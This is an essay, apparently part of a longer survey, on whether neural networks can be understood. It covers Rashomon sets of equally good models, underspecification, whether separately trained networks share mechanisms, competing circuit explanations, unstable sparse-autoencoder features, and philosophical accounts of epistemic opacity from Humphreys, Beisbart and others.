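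The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training required the combined network to predict text well even when some layers came from one model and some from the other. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and test its parts in the dense one. This would avoid replacing a capable model with a weaker one, but the sparse model is again a stand-in for the dense model and might take different steps from it between bridges.

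## Many equally good models and the question of shared mechanisms

Two models can give the same answers by different steps, even when both are short equations. In 2001, Breiman described a statistician who wants to predict some quantity using only five of 30 variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Statisticians usually keep the equation with the lowest error, but many others generally come within 1% of that error. The three equations Breiman printed as an illustration used 14 variables between them, and only one variable appeared in more than one equation. Someone who trusted the first equation would think that variable 12 matters and variable 7 doesn't, while someone who trusted the third would think the opposite.

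Neural networks behaved the same way. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to a crime tell conflicting stories.

The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

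R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the margin. If the best decision tree makes errors in 10% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with an error of up to 11%. Finding these trees by checking every possible tree is infeasible even when the trees are small. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, cite more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of depth four on 10 yes-or-no variables. But Rudin (2025) says in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that newer programs can find all the good small trees for a given data set.

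Rudin and her collaborators find large Rashomon sets encouraging, because a set with many good models probably includes a readable one. Others see them as a warning that explaining one member reveals little about the world or about the next model someone trains.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when the encouraging conclusion holds. They measured the size of the set of good models by the Rashomon ratio, its share of all models in the class. Suppose a class contains 500 simple models, and treat them as a random sample of the class. If 1% of all models in the class were good, the chance that at least one simple model is good would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If only one model in 100,000 were good, that chance would be about 0.5%.

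Real simple models are not a random sample, so the main theorem relies on three other conditions:

- The loss is smooth, so models with similar outputs have similar losses. Formally, the difference in loss is at most K times the distance between the models, for some constant K.
- Every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of models, where a ball is everything within distance δ of some model.

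Each such ball contains a simple model, which must be good because every model in the ball is good. The set therefore contains at least as many good simple models as there are separate balls that fit inside it.

The result depends mainly on the condition that a simple model lies near the best complex one. If K is 1 and the simple model is within 0.01 of the complex one, its loss is at most 0.01 higher, however many other good models exist. A large Rashomon set gives people more simple models to choose from, but it doesn't ensure that any simple model is close to the best complex one.

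This condition is also harder to meet when there are many inputs. Semenova and colleagues cite a guarantee for approximation by functions made of constant pieces, like the leaves of a decision tree. With N pieces and d inputs, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Ignoring the constants, an error of 0.1 takes 100 pieces with two inputs and ten billion pieces with ten inputs. Many real relationships are far easier to approximate than the guarantee's worst case, but the argument is still much more convincing for a table with a few meaningful columns than for a photograph.

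Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest an easy indirect check: run several standard methods on the data. If the methods are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. They also tried increasingly complex classes of trees and polynomials on 52 public data sets. In every case, the extra complexity reduced the error at first, but after a certain point it mainly reduced the share of good models.

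Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why Rashomon ratios are often large for data from courts, hospitals and lenders. Their answer was that such data are noisy. A short calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a share q of the labels is wrong at random, and a model's error against the true labels is e. Its measured error is then

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e

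Without noise, models with true errors of 5% and 10% are five points apart. If 30% of the labels are wrong, their measured errors are 32% and 34%, so a margin of two points includes both. Noise also leads analysts to switch to a simpler class of models, because complex models do worse on new cases when the data are noisy. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good.

Rudin uses this reasoning against Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. She thinks he saw a conflict because he considered only linear models and the trees his own 1984 program produced, which were not the best possible. She limits her argument to noisy problems, where the outcome depends partly on chance, such as predicting an arrest. She counts vision and language as problems without noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She writes that on many noisy problems large networks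 "haven't made a dent", "because they can't", although they dominate in vision and language.

That last part is too strong. Loan defaults are noisy, yet TabPFN-3 predicted them clearly better than logistic regression did, even when data were scarce. A readable model that predicts them equally well may exist, but networks can evidently do better than some simple methods on noisy data.

Language doesn't fit her definition of a noise-free problem either. After the words "she opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window", so the preceding text does not determine the next word. If noise were enough to guarantee a good simple model, some rule list should predict text about as well as GPT-4 does, but none comes close. Language seems to lack simple models that lie near the good complex ones.

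### What one good model says about the world

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) illustrates the more pessimistic view. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four factors, trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores accurately, and used SHAP to measure how much each factor mattered. The five explanations differed from each other and from the truth. For example, the value for credit history should have been 31.25, but SHAP gave values between 27.7 and 35.4 across the five models.

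This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. All five models correctly ranked credit inquiries first and credit history second. They disagreed only about the order of the other two factors, whose true values were almost equal (25 and 24). But the four factors were independent, which made the problem easy. If two variables usually rise and fall together, a model can rely on either one, as in Breiman's hepatitis records.

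More data can reduce the disagreement. On five public data sets, Poiret and colleagues found that the explanations of equally good models gradually converged as the number of examples grew. But more examples of the same kind don't help if two possible causes always occur together.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the historical example of miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up filth often improved people's health. More records of smells and deaths would not necessarily have shown that germs were responsible, because the germs and the smells came from the same places. Showing this took new kinds of evidence that separated germs from smells. McCormick concludes that accurate predictions and a coherent story are not enough to show that someone has found the mechanism.

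He also explains that a question has a reliable answer if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. The same idea applies to a Rashomon set. If every good model predicts a higher risk for older patients, that conclusion doesn't depend on which model a hospital chooses. But if half of them predict a lower risk, a conclusion drawn from just one model is unreliable.

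McCormick is concerned with mechanisms in the world rather than inside a model. A formula that predicts cholera from smells may rest on a mistaken idea of what causes cholera, but anyone can follow how it produces its predictions.

### Same training, different behaviour

The existence of many equally good models is also a problem for someone who cares only about predictions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does. A network can then learn to recognise cows by their shape or by the grass. Both methods work on test photographs from the same collection, so finding out which one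 the network learned requires a different kind of photograph, such as one of a cow on a beach.

The researchers trained many copies of the same network, changing only the random seed, a number that sets such things as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests on the copies to check behaviour that ordinary test data don't cover. A stress test may compare accuracy for different groups of people, use images from a different camera, or change one detail of an input that should not affect the output.

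How much the random seed affects a model's accuracy depends on the test. One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained from different seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies were about 76% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, their average accuracy was about 20% and the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points.

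D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from patients' records. They distinguish it from the kind of failure in the pneumonia data. Any model that fitted those records as well as possible would have learned the misleading pattern about asthma, so training another copy would not have helped. With underspecification, different copies have different faults. One of them may behave as its designers want, but they can't identify it using the usual test data. They have to test for the behaviour they need or build it into the training, which does not necessarily reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

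This limits what anyone gains by studying a single network. If a hospital examines its model and then retrains it with a new seed, the findings may not apply to the new version. How much of the work it has to repeat depends on what the two versions have in common.

### Comparing separately trained networks

People often mix up three questions: whether different models share a mechanism, whether one model can have several equally good accounts of its mechanism, and whether a feature-extraction method produces the same list of features each time someone uses it. The answers can differ, and they have different consequences for opacity.

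The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in *Zoom In*, partly because they had found curve detectors in several image networks with different designs. They considered it speculative because a few examples could not show how general the pattern was.

Comparing two networks' weights directly doesn't work, because a layer of ten neurons can be in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, as long as the connections move with the neurons. Researchers therefore have to match neurons by their behaviour. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues did this for copies of an AlexNet-style network trained from different random starting points, by looking for neurons whose activations rose and fell together across many images. Only some neurons had a close match in the other copies. In other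 cases, small groups of neurons in two networks covered the same set of directions, but the individual neurons differed, as they would if one group were a rotated version of the other, so comparing single neurons would miss the match.

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison of GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds. Only 1–5% of the neurons consistently activated on the same inputs in different models, and most of these had a clear interpretation. The models may share a larger percentage of their features, because a feature can be a single neuron in one model and a mixture of neurons in another. The number units in the LSTM grammar model reappeared in copies with other starting points, which shows that training can repeatedly concentrate an important function in a few neurons.

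Huh and colleagues (2024) compared models by which inputs they represent as similar, rather than by their individual neurons. For each input, they listed its nearest neighbours in one model's space of activations and counted how many were also its neighbours in another's. More capable models tended to share more neighbours, even when one was a language model given captions and the other an image model given the matching pictures. The researchers suggested that models are converging on a shared representation of the world. But the best score between language and image models was only about 0.16 out of 1, which for lists of ten neighbours would mean fewer than two in common on average.

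More recent comparisons have also found similarities. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert the vectors that one model uses to represent texts into those of another, without showing it which vectors came from the same text. The converted vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones, so the two models' vector spaces must have had much the same shape. The 2026 study of tabular foundation models found that quite different models make predictions by comparing new rows with labelled ones. This goes further because it concerns what the models do with their representations.

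### The clock and the pizza

Networks with similar representations can still compute in different ways. Small networks trained on modular addition, the way hours add on a clock (10 plus 4 makes 2), are a clear example. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that these networks place the numbers around circles, representing each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The networks then find the sum in one of two main ways.

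The method they call the clock adds the angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. The other method, which they call the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint between two numbers on a circle lies in the direction of half their sum or opposite it, and doubling its angle gives the sum in either case. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, which doubles to 6. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1, which doubles to 2. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A network that uses this method therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle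 are not opposite on the others.

Researchers can tell the two methods apart by moving each point separately, slightly and in the same direction, and comparing the effects on the output. The effects are the same with the pizza method, because it uses only the sum of the two points, but usually differ with the clock method. Using tests like this, Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several methods in parallel.

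Whether this refutes universality depends on how much detail the shared mechanism has to include. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the different solutions are all versions of one more abstract algorithm, which combines partial information about the sum from several circles. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had found something similar for a broader class of problems, such as finding the result of two successive shuffles of a list. They reported that all their networks used methods from one family, but that which ones a particular network learned was arbitrary. They called the evidence for universality mixed.

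The strong version of the claim about arbitrariness, that no comparison will find a shared mechanism, is therefore false. Comparisons have found different mechanisms in equally good models, as the weaker version holds, but this does not make any one of those models opaque. Researchers understand the clock and the pizza well enough to predict which inputs will cause trouble for each, just as a programmer can read two programs that sort a list by different methods.

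The choice between equally good models can still be arbitrary in a way that matters to people. Suppose two lenders use models that each judge 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly. If the models make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 200 applicants. An applicant whom one model refuses and the other would accept can reasonably ask why the lender chose the model that refused them, and even a complete account of how that model works would not answer the question.

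### Several accounts of one network

The problem is more serious if several conflicting accounts of the same network all pass the same tests, because passing them would then not show that researchers had found the mechanism. This is the Rashomon effect again, but with competing descriptions of a network instead of the data.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

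The researchers first listed every circuit in the network and ran each one on its own. Eighty-five of them always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the steps of each one under patching. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, a perfect score on Geiger and colleagues' measure. Both algorithms had at least one such match.

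Larger networks had many more accounts. These are the median numbers, leaving out networks for which the search found none:

| Search method | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find circuits, then interpret them | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then look for it | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the other search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits. But they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, so the result provides little evidence about large layers.

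Some of these conflicts are less serious than they appear from the numbers. Suppose half of a network computes XOR by the first method and half by the second. Each half gives 1 or 0, the output is their average, and an average above 0.25 counts as "yes". Either half would then give the right answers even if the other always gave 0, so both would count as perfect circuits, although they use different algorithms. But neither is the whole mechanism, because the network uses both. Patching one half while leaving the other alone would reveal this, since the output would also depend on the half that the explanation left out. The circuit search did not include such a test and only checked whether a circuit could do the task by itself.

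The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed patching tests. Some may describe the same value as it moves from one layer to the next. But two different algorithms can both perfectly match the same network in a patching test, so a perfect match does not identify a unique mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network, several can be acceptable. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Those who want a single explanation need stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for everything an explanation leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation in these experiments.

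Researchers have had a disagreement of this kind about the networks that combine shuffles. After Chughtai and colleagues published their account, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different algorithm. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed a more complete explanation and tested it by turning it into a mathematical proof of how accurate a network must be. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five items. But they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, so the stricter test helped to decide between the rival accounts.

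Researchers studying a network are in a much better position than doctors studying miasma were. They can change any activation, repeat the experiment as often as they like and design interventions for which two explanations of the network predict different results. If no intervention distinguishes the explanations, the difference between them has no effect on what the network does. The danger is that researchers will stop looking once they find one explanation that passes a few tests.

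McCormick's rule is useful here too. If every account that passes the tests implies that a lending model uses the applicant's sex, a regulator doesn't need to know which account is right. If only some do, the tests have not answered her question. Nobody can list every account of a large language model, so she would have to rely on researchers who had tried hard to find rival accounts. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such models, but a claim that the problem disappears at larger scales would need justification.

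### Different feature lists from the same activations

Extraction methods can produce different results even when the network and the data stay the same. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

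The low overlap could mean that many of the features are artefacts of the method, or that each list is incomplete. If a model had 500,000 real features and each autoencoder found 131,000 of them at random, two lists would share about 26% of their features, even though every feature in both was real. Incompleteness probably isn't the whole explanation, because autoencoders tend to find common features first, which should make the lists more alike.

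How much the lists vary also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found that lists from TopK autoencoders varied more than lists from an older design that penalizes the size of the values. Song and colleagues reported later in 2025 that, with suitable choices, TopK autoencoders could reach an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. Stability does not prove accuracy, however, because a program that always returned the same 131,000 arbitrary directions would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model.

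The model's weights were the same every time, so none of this shows that the model itself is ambiguous. But a researcher who starts with a different list of features may draw a different circuit graph. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by training with a fixed library of named concepts. Two models trained with that library would have the same vocabulary, but they could still differ in how they determine when each concept applies.

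## Epistemic opacity in the philosophy of science

Even if researchers agreed on one account of a network and one list of its features, they could not check that account against every calculation the network makes, because there are too many. Philosophers of science call this problem epistemic opacity. They first discussed it in connection with computer simulations, and the basic argument is not specific to neural networks, since it depends on how much arithmetic a person can do.

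### More steps than anyone can check

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. In a book four years earlier, Humphreys had used only the weaker notion, writing that many simulations are opaque "because most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification".

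Both kinds of opacity are relative to a person, and the weaker kind is also relative to a time. A spreadsheet may be opaque to a new employee on Monday but not on Friday, and it was probably never opaque to the colleague who wrote it. Essential opacity, the stronger kind, does not go away with study. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to tying opacity so closely to people and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations.

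Humphreys thought that simulations had changed how scientists get from a theory to its predictions. Before the 1940s, scientists could not automate this process in a way that hid the details from everyone. Now a computer can do so many calculations, so quickly, that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand them.

The argument also applies to language models. A model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. At one operation per second, a person would need about 500 years to check a single token and about 150,000 years to check a 300-token answer. A million people dividing the work perfectly might check a token in under five hours, but each would know only a millionth of the calculation.

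In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser describes how Gaspard de Prony produced huge mathematical tables during the French Revolution by dividing the work among human calculators. Each did a few simple steps without needing to understand the rest. A leading mathematician could in principle check any step because the whole process followed a plan, whereas nobody planned the steps inside a trained neural network.

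### From simulations to neural networks

Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds of opacity, and the one that results from machine learning at scale is closest to what Humphreys had in mind. But trained networks are also opaque in a way that most simulations are not. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) gives the example of a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could try to explain this number by describing the electrons in the computer or by listing its calculations, but either explanation would be far too long for anyone to know. A third explanation is manageable because the scientists know the starting conditions and the equations for the air and the oceans, and have evidence that the program solves those equations properly.

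A language model doesn't come with the third kind of explanation, because nobody wrote equations for how it should answer a question about Texas. Researchers who look for features and circuits are trying to supply such an explanation afterwards.

In 2022, Florian Boge distinguished two dimensions of opacity along similar lines. One is not knowing how a network works, and the other is not knowing what it has learned from its data. Suppose a network predicts heart disease from photographs of the eye. Researchers might trace its prediction to one feature in the last layer without knowing what that feature corresponds to in the eye. Or they might edit the photographs and find that the network relies on the width of the blood vessels, without knowing how its layers measure that width.

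Kathleen Creel had already divided the question of how a program works into three parts in 2020. Take a program that sorts a list of names:

- Algorithmic transparency means knowing the overall procedure, for example that the program keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. (Lipton's term of the same name concerned the training procedure instead.)
- Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that procedure.
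- Run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular computer ran the program on particular data.

The last of these matters even for a network whose weights are public. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. On most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one a language model picks, and nobody could find the cause by reading the weights.

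### Trusting a process nobody can check

Humphreys concluded in 2004 that people would have to stop insisting on transparency in computational science, but he left open what should replace it. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. People can therefore be justified in trusting a reliable thermometer even if, like most people, they could not explain how it works.

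Durán and Formanek listed several grounds for thinking a simulation reliable. Its developers can check whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match observations, and whether those results survive small changes to its assumptions. Experts can judge whether the assumptions make sense, and the method may have a long record of successes and failures. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) presents computational reliabilism as an "externalist" theory for algorithms in general, in which a belief can be justified by something the believer doesn't know.

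This approach accepts that the process is opaque but denies that this prevents knowledge. It resembles London's argument about drugs and has a similar weakness, because a good record supports trust only in cases like those it covers. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below one in 1,000. The result provides little evidence about other kinds of case.

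Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, as an example. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this mistake, since they contain few labelled apples. But researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

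Scientists have a reason to expect a weather simulation to remain reliable in conditions they haven't tested, because its equations describe how air moves in those conditions too. They often lack such a reason for a neural network. Research on the network's mechanism could sometimes provide one, so reliabilists have grounds to welcome such research even though they do not think knowledge always requires it.

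### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that an opaque network can also guide discovery, as long as scientists justify the resulting idea in some other way. In 2021, for example, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others and looked at which inputs affected its predictions most. This suggested a theorem, which they then proved without relying on the network.

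Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people can understand a phenomenon through a model they don't understand. In her view, the main obstacle is often a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so a network that classifies moles may add to their understanding despite its opacity.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart tries to determine when scientists can use a deep neural network to understand a phenomenon. He considers a scientist who trains a network, uses it to predict a thunderstorm, and wants to know why it occurs. To understand this, she needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must also accept the explanation, have good reason to accept it, and be able to use it, for example to work out what would have happened if the air had been slightly drier.

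A prediction alone doesn't give a scientist an explanation. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues forecast the weather with 32 neural networks that contained almost no meteorology, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. A scientist who sees only these forecasts can't tell whether the networks learned something equivalent to the laws of fluid motion, so she has no explanation to accept or use. Beisbart allows that she could still learn something explanatory by investigating further, so his conclusion is compatible with Duede's and with much of what Sullivan says.

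Beisbart also discusses a network that did contain a law of nature. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained it on the orbits of the planets, then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it with a program that searches for formulas. But they had built two of Newton's other laws into the network's design, which Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

The networks that learned modular addition are a partial counterexample. Researchers found circles and trigonometry inside them, though nobody had built in either. However, these networks model arithmetic rather than an event in the world, and the researchers could recognise the formulas because they already knew them. If a weather network relied on a regularity that no meteorologist had thought of, researchers might have to invent a concept for it as well as trace the network's circuits.

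### Which steps a person has to know

Kästner and Crook reply more directly to Humphreys. They accept his definition but do not think the relevant elements have to be single calculations. They argue that an element can be any robust pattern that underlies a system's behaviour and bears on what someone wants to know about it.

They base this on how biologists explain things. To explain how the heart moves blood in one direction, a biologist divides the task into smaller ones, such as squeezing the blood and stopping it from flowing back. She then finds the part that does each, here the muscle and the valves. Philosophers call these steps decomposition and localisation. Building a pump on the same plan, a step called recomposition, supports the explanation if the pump behaves like a heart. The explanation does not have to include the heart's atoms. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy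 for XAI*, notes that such explanations stop at parts that the field regards as unproblematic.

Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but its procedure takes a few sentences to describe. The researchers' copy of the circuit, with hand-set weights, served as the recomposition. When critics object that a model with 175 billion weights is too large to analyze this way, Kästner and Crook answer that the same patterns often recur, so one description can cover many weights.

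This is a good answer for curve detectors, but curve detection is a small part of one image classifier. Kästner and Crook hope for explanations of how whole systems work. In large language models, researchers got satisfying accounts from attribution graphs for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Kästner and Crook themselves say it is an empirical question how far a network divides into understandable parts.

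Creel doubted that a map of parts would help much with a deep network, whose parts are "tiny, simple, and numerous". Rabiza replies that neurons were the wrong parts to map, and that circuits and features can make a network's structure much more transparent. He does not think they provide Creel's other two kinds of transparency. That seems right for large language models, where researchers know some of the parts but not the overall procedure, but it is too pessimistic for small networks such as those that do modular addition, where researchers worked out the procedure.

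### Whether mechanistic research refutes essential opacity

Applied to a language model, the argument for essential opacity needs three premises:

1. A process is opaque to a person unless she can know all its relevant elements.
2. Each of the 16 billion operations behind a token is a relevant element.
3. No person can know 16 billion operations.

Mechanistic research does not affect the third premise, since finding a circuit does not help anyone check every multiplication. The doubtful premise is the second, which Beisbart thinks puts Humphreys in a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the atmosphere at a given hour, a scientist can know them. If they are as small as single additions, it is unclear why each one should be relevant. Humphreys himself mentions that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential while another finds it too trivial to include.

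Some evidence suggests that many of a network's small steps are irrelevant to most questions about it. Tigges and colleagues, for example, could set most neuron activations in one model's experts to zero with little effect on its average loss. But leaving steps out is not enough, because even if 99.9% of the 16 billion operations were irrelevant, the remaining 16 million would still take six months to check.

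Grouping steps together saves more effort. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a record of every molecule in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. The temperature depends on the molecules, but a person who knows their average energy can ignore their individual speeds. Similarly, a feature that summarises thousands of a network's weights could let a person ignore the individual weights.

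Humphreys also accepts that a shorter way to calculate a result can remove opacity. Suppose a simulation follows a falling ball for five seconds in steps of a millionth of a second. Checking its five million steps at one per second would take 58 days. But without air resistance, the ball falls ½ × 9.8 × 5², or 122.5 metres, which anyone can check in a minute. When critics imagined someone finding exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation, Humphreys replied that the opacity of the relation between model and application "would disappear". A short, accurate account of a network's computation would have a similar effect, though few accounts of large models are nearly as exact as the formula for the ball.

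The number of relevant elements depends on the question. Someone who asks whether a computer calculated a token correctly may have to consider every operation, because one error could change the result. Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" needs to know far less. Nobody yet knows which elements are relevant to whether a model will ever help a user build a weapon. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly holds that the best explanation depends on what the person already knows, what they want to do and how much precision they need.

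Beisbart objects that if relevance depends on people's interests, a process could stop being opaque to someone merely because she stopped caring about it. This is a problem if each person may choose which elements are relevant, but it is less serious if people choose only the question, because experiments can then show which parts of the network affect the answer.

Humphreys also described opacity as the inability of any human to "examine and justify every element" of the computation. Explaining a few features of a large language model doesn't let anyone do that, so critics can fairly object that the model remains essentially opaque in this sense. No discovery about its features will change this. But the same is true of a weather forecast or a modern video game, so this kind of opacity doesn't set neural networks apart, and we can infer little from it about whether people can understand them.

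Surveying every step of a computation would not be enough to understand it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She might know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step without grasping which earlier values caused this, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart therefore proposes a broader definition, in which a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. San Pedro also argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity is a matter of degree. By Beisbart's definition, mechanistic research has made language models somewhat less opaque.

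Whether mechanistic interpretability can make neural networks much less opaque depends on whether the higher-level elements are few and familiar enough for people to grasp. The optimistic view, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They present it as a conjecture, and think that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. Success in explaining selected circuits makes the conjecture more plausible but cannot establish it for everything a large model does.

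Whether a process is opaque may also depend on what help a person can use to examine it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko said that nobody could survey the proof, because people could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed it, with a computer as their tool. Interpretability researchers now use language models to describe thousands of neurons and features. A person who reads those descriptions may understand a network better, but she is trusting a second opaque model to describe the first. Her justification then depends partly on that model's reliability, so Durán and Formanek's approach also applies here.

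### Finding the cause of a failure

*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines a model as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. For example, a circuit that takes researchers six months to find would not help a judge who has to rule tomorrow.

Schliesser thinks the problem language models create is at least partly an old one. Governments have long had to rely on officials whose work they could not follow in detail, and they created auditors, archives and courts partly to cope with that. He worries that organisations are now using language models in place of steps that people could check, which makes the old problem worse and failures harder to learn from.

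Engineers usually learn from an accident by working backwards from the damage to the cause. After a plane crash, investigators study the flight recorder and may reassemble the wreckage in a hangar. After a disaster involving a language model, investigators may be able to show that the model's output contributed, but not which instructions or internal states produced it. Schliesser writes that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

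Schliesser is too pessimistic about recording what happens inside a model. A company that keeps the weights, the full input and the random choices made while generating the text can usually run the model again and save every activation, apart from small differences due to rounding. A flight recorder captures far less. Investigators can also change one activation at a time and see whether the failure still happens, but they cannot rerun a plane crash this way. It is harder to know which of billions of numbers to examine, and the company may not have kept what is needed to rerun the model. In a discussion below the post, Schliesser said he did not want to rule out future methods that would make a model's internal steps easier to audit.

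Schliesser cites George Smith, a philosopher who also investigated turbine failures, on air safety. Smith thought that when investigators cannot rule out a possible cause of a crash, that could be reason enough to guard against it in future, even without any evidence that it was responsible. This is practical for an aircraft because engineers can list most of the parts that might have failed. Investigators of a language model cannot yet make such a list, and they would be unable to rule out much of the model's activity as a cause.
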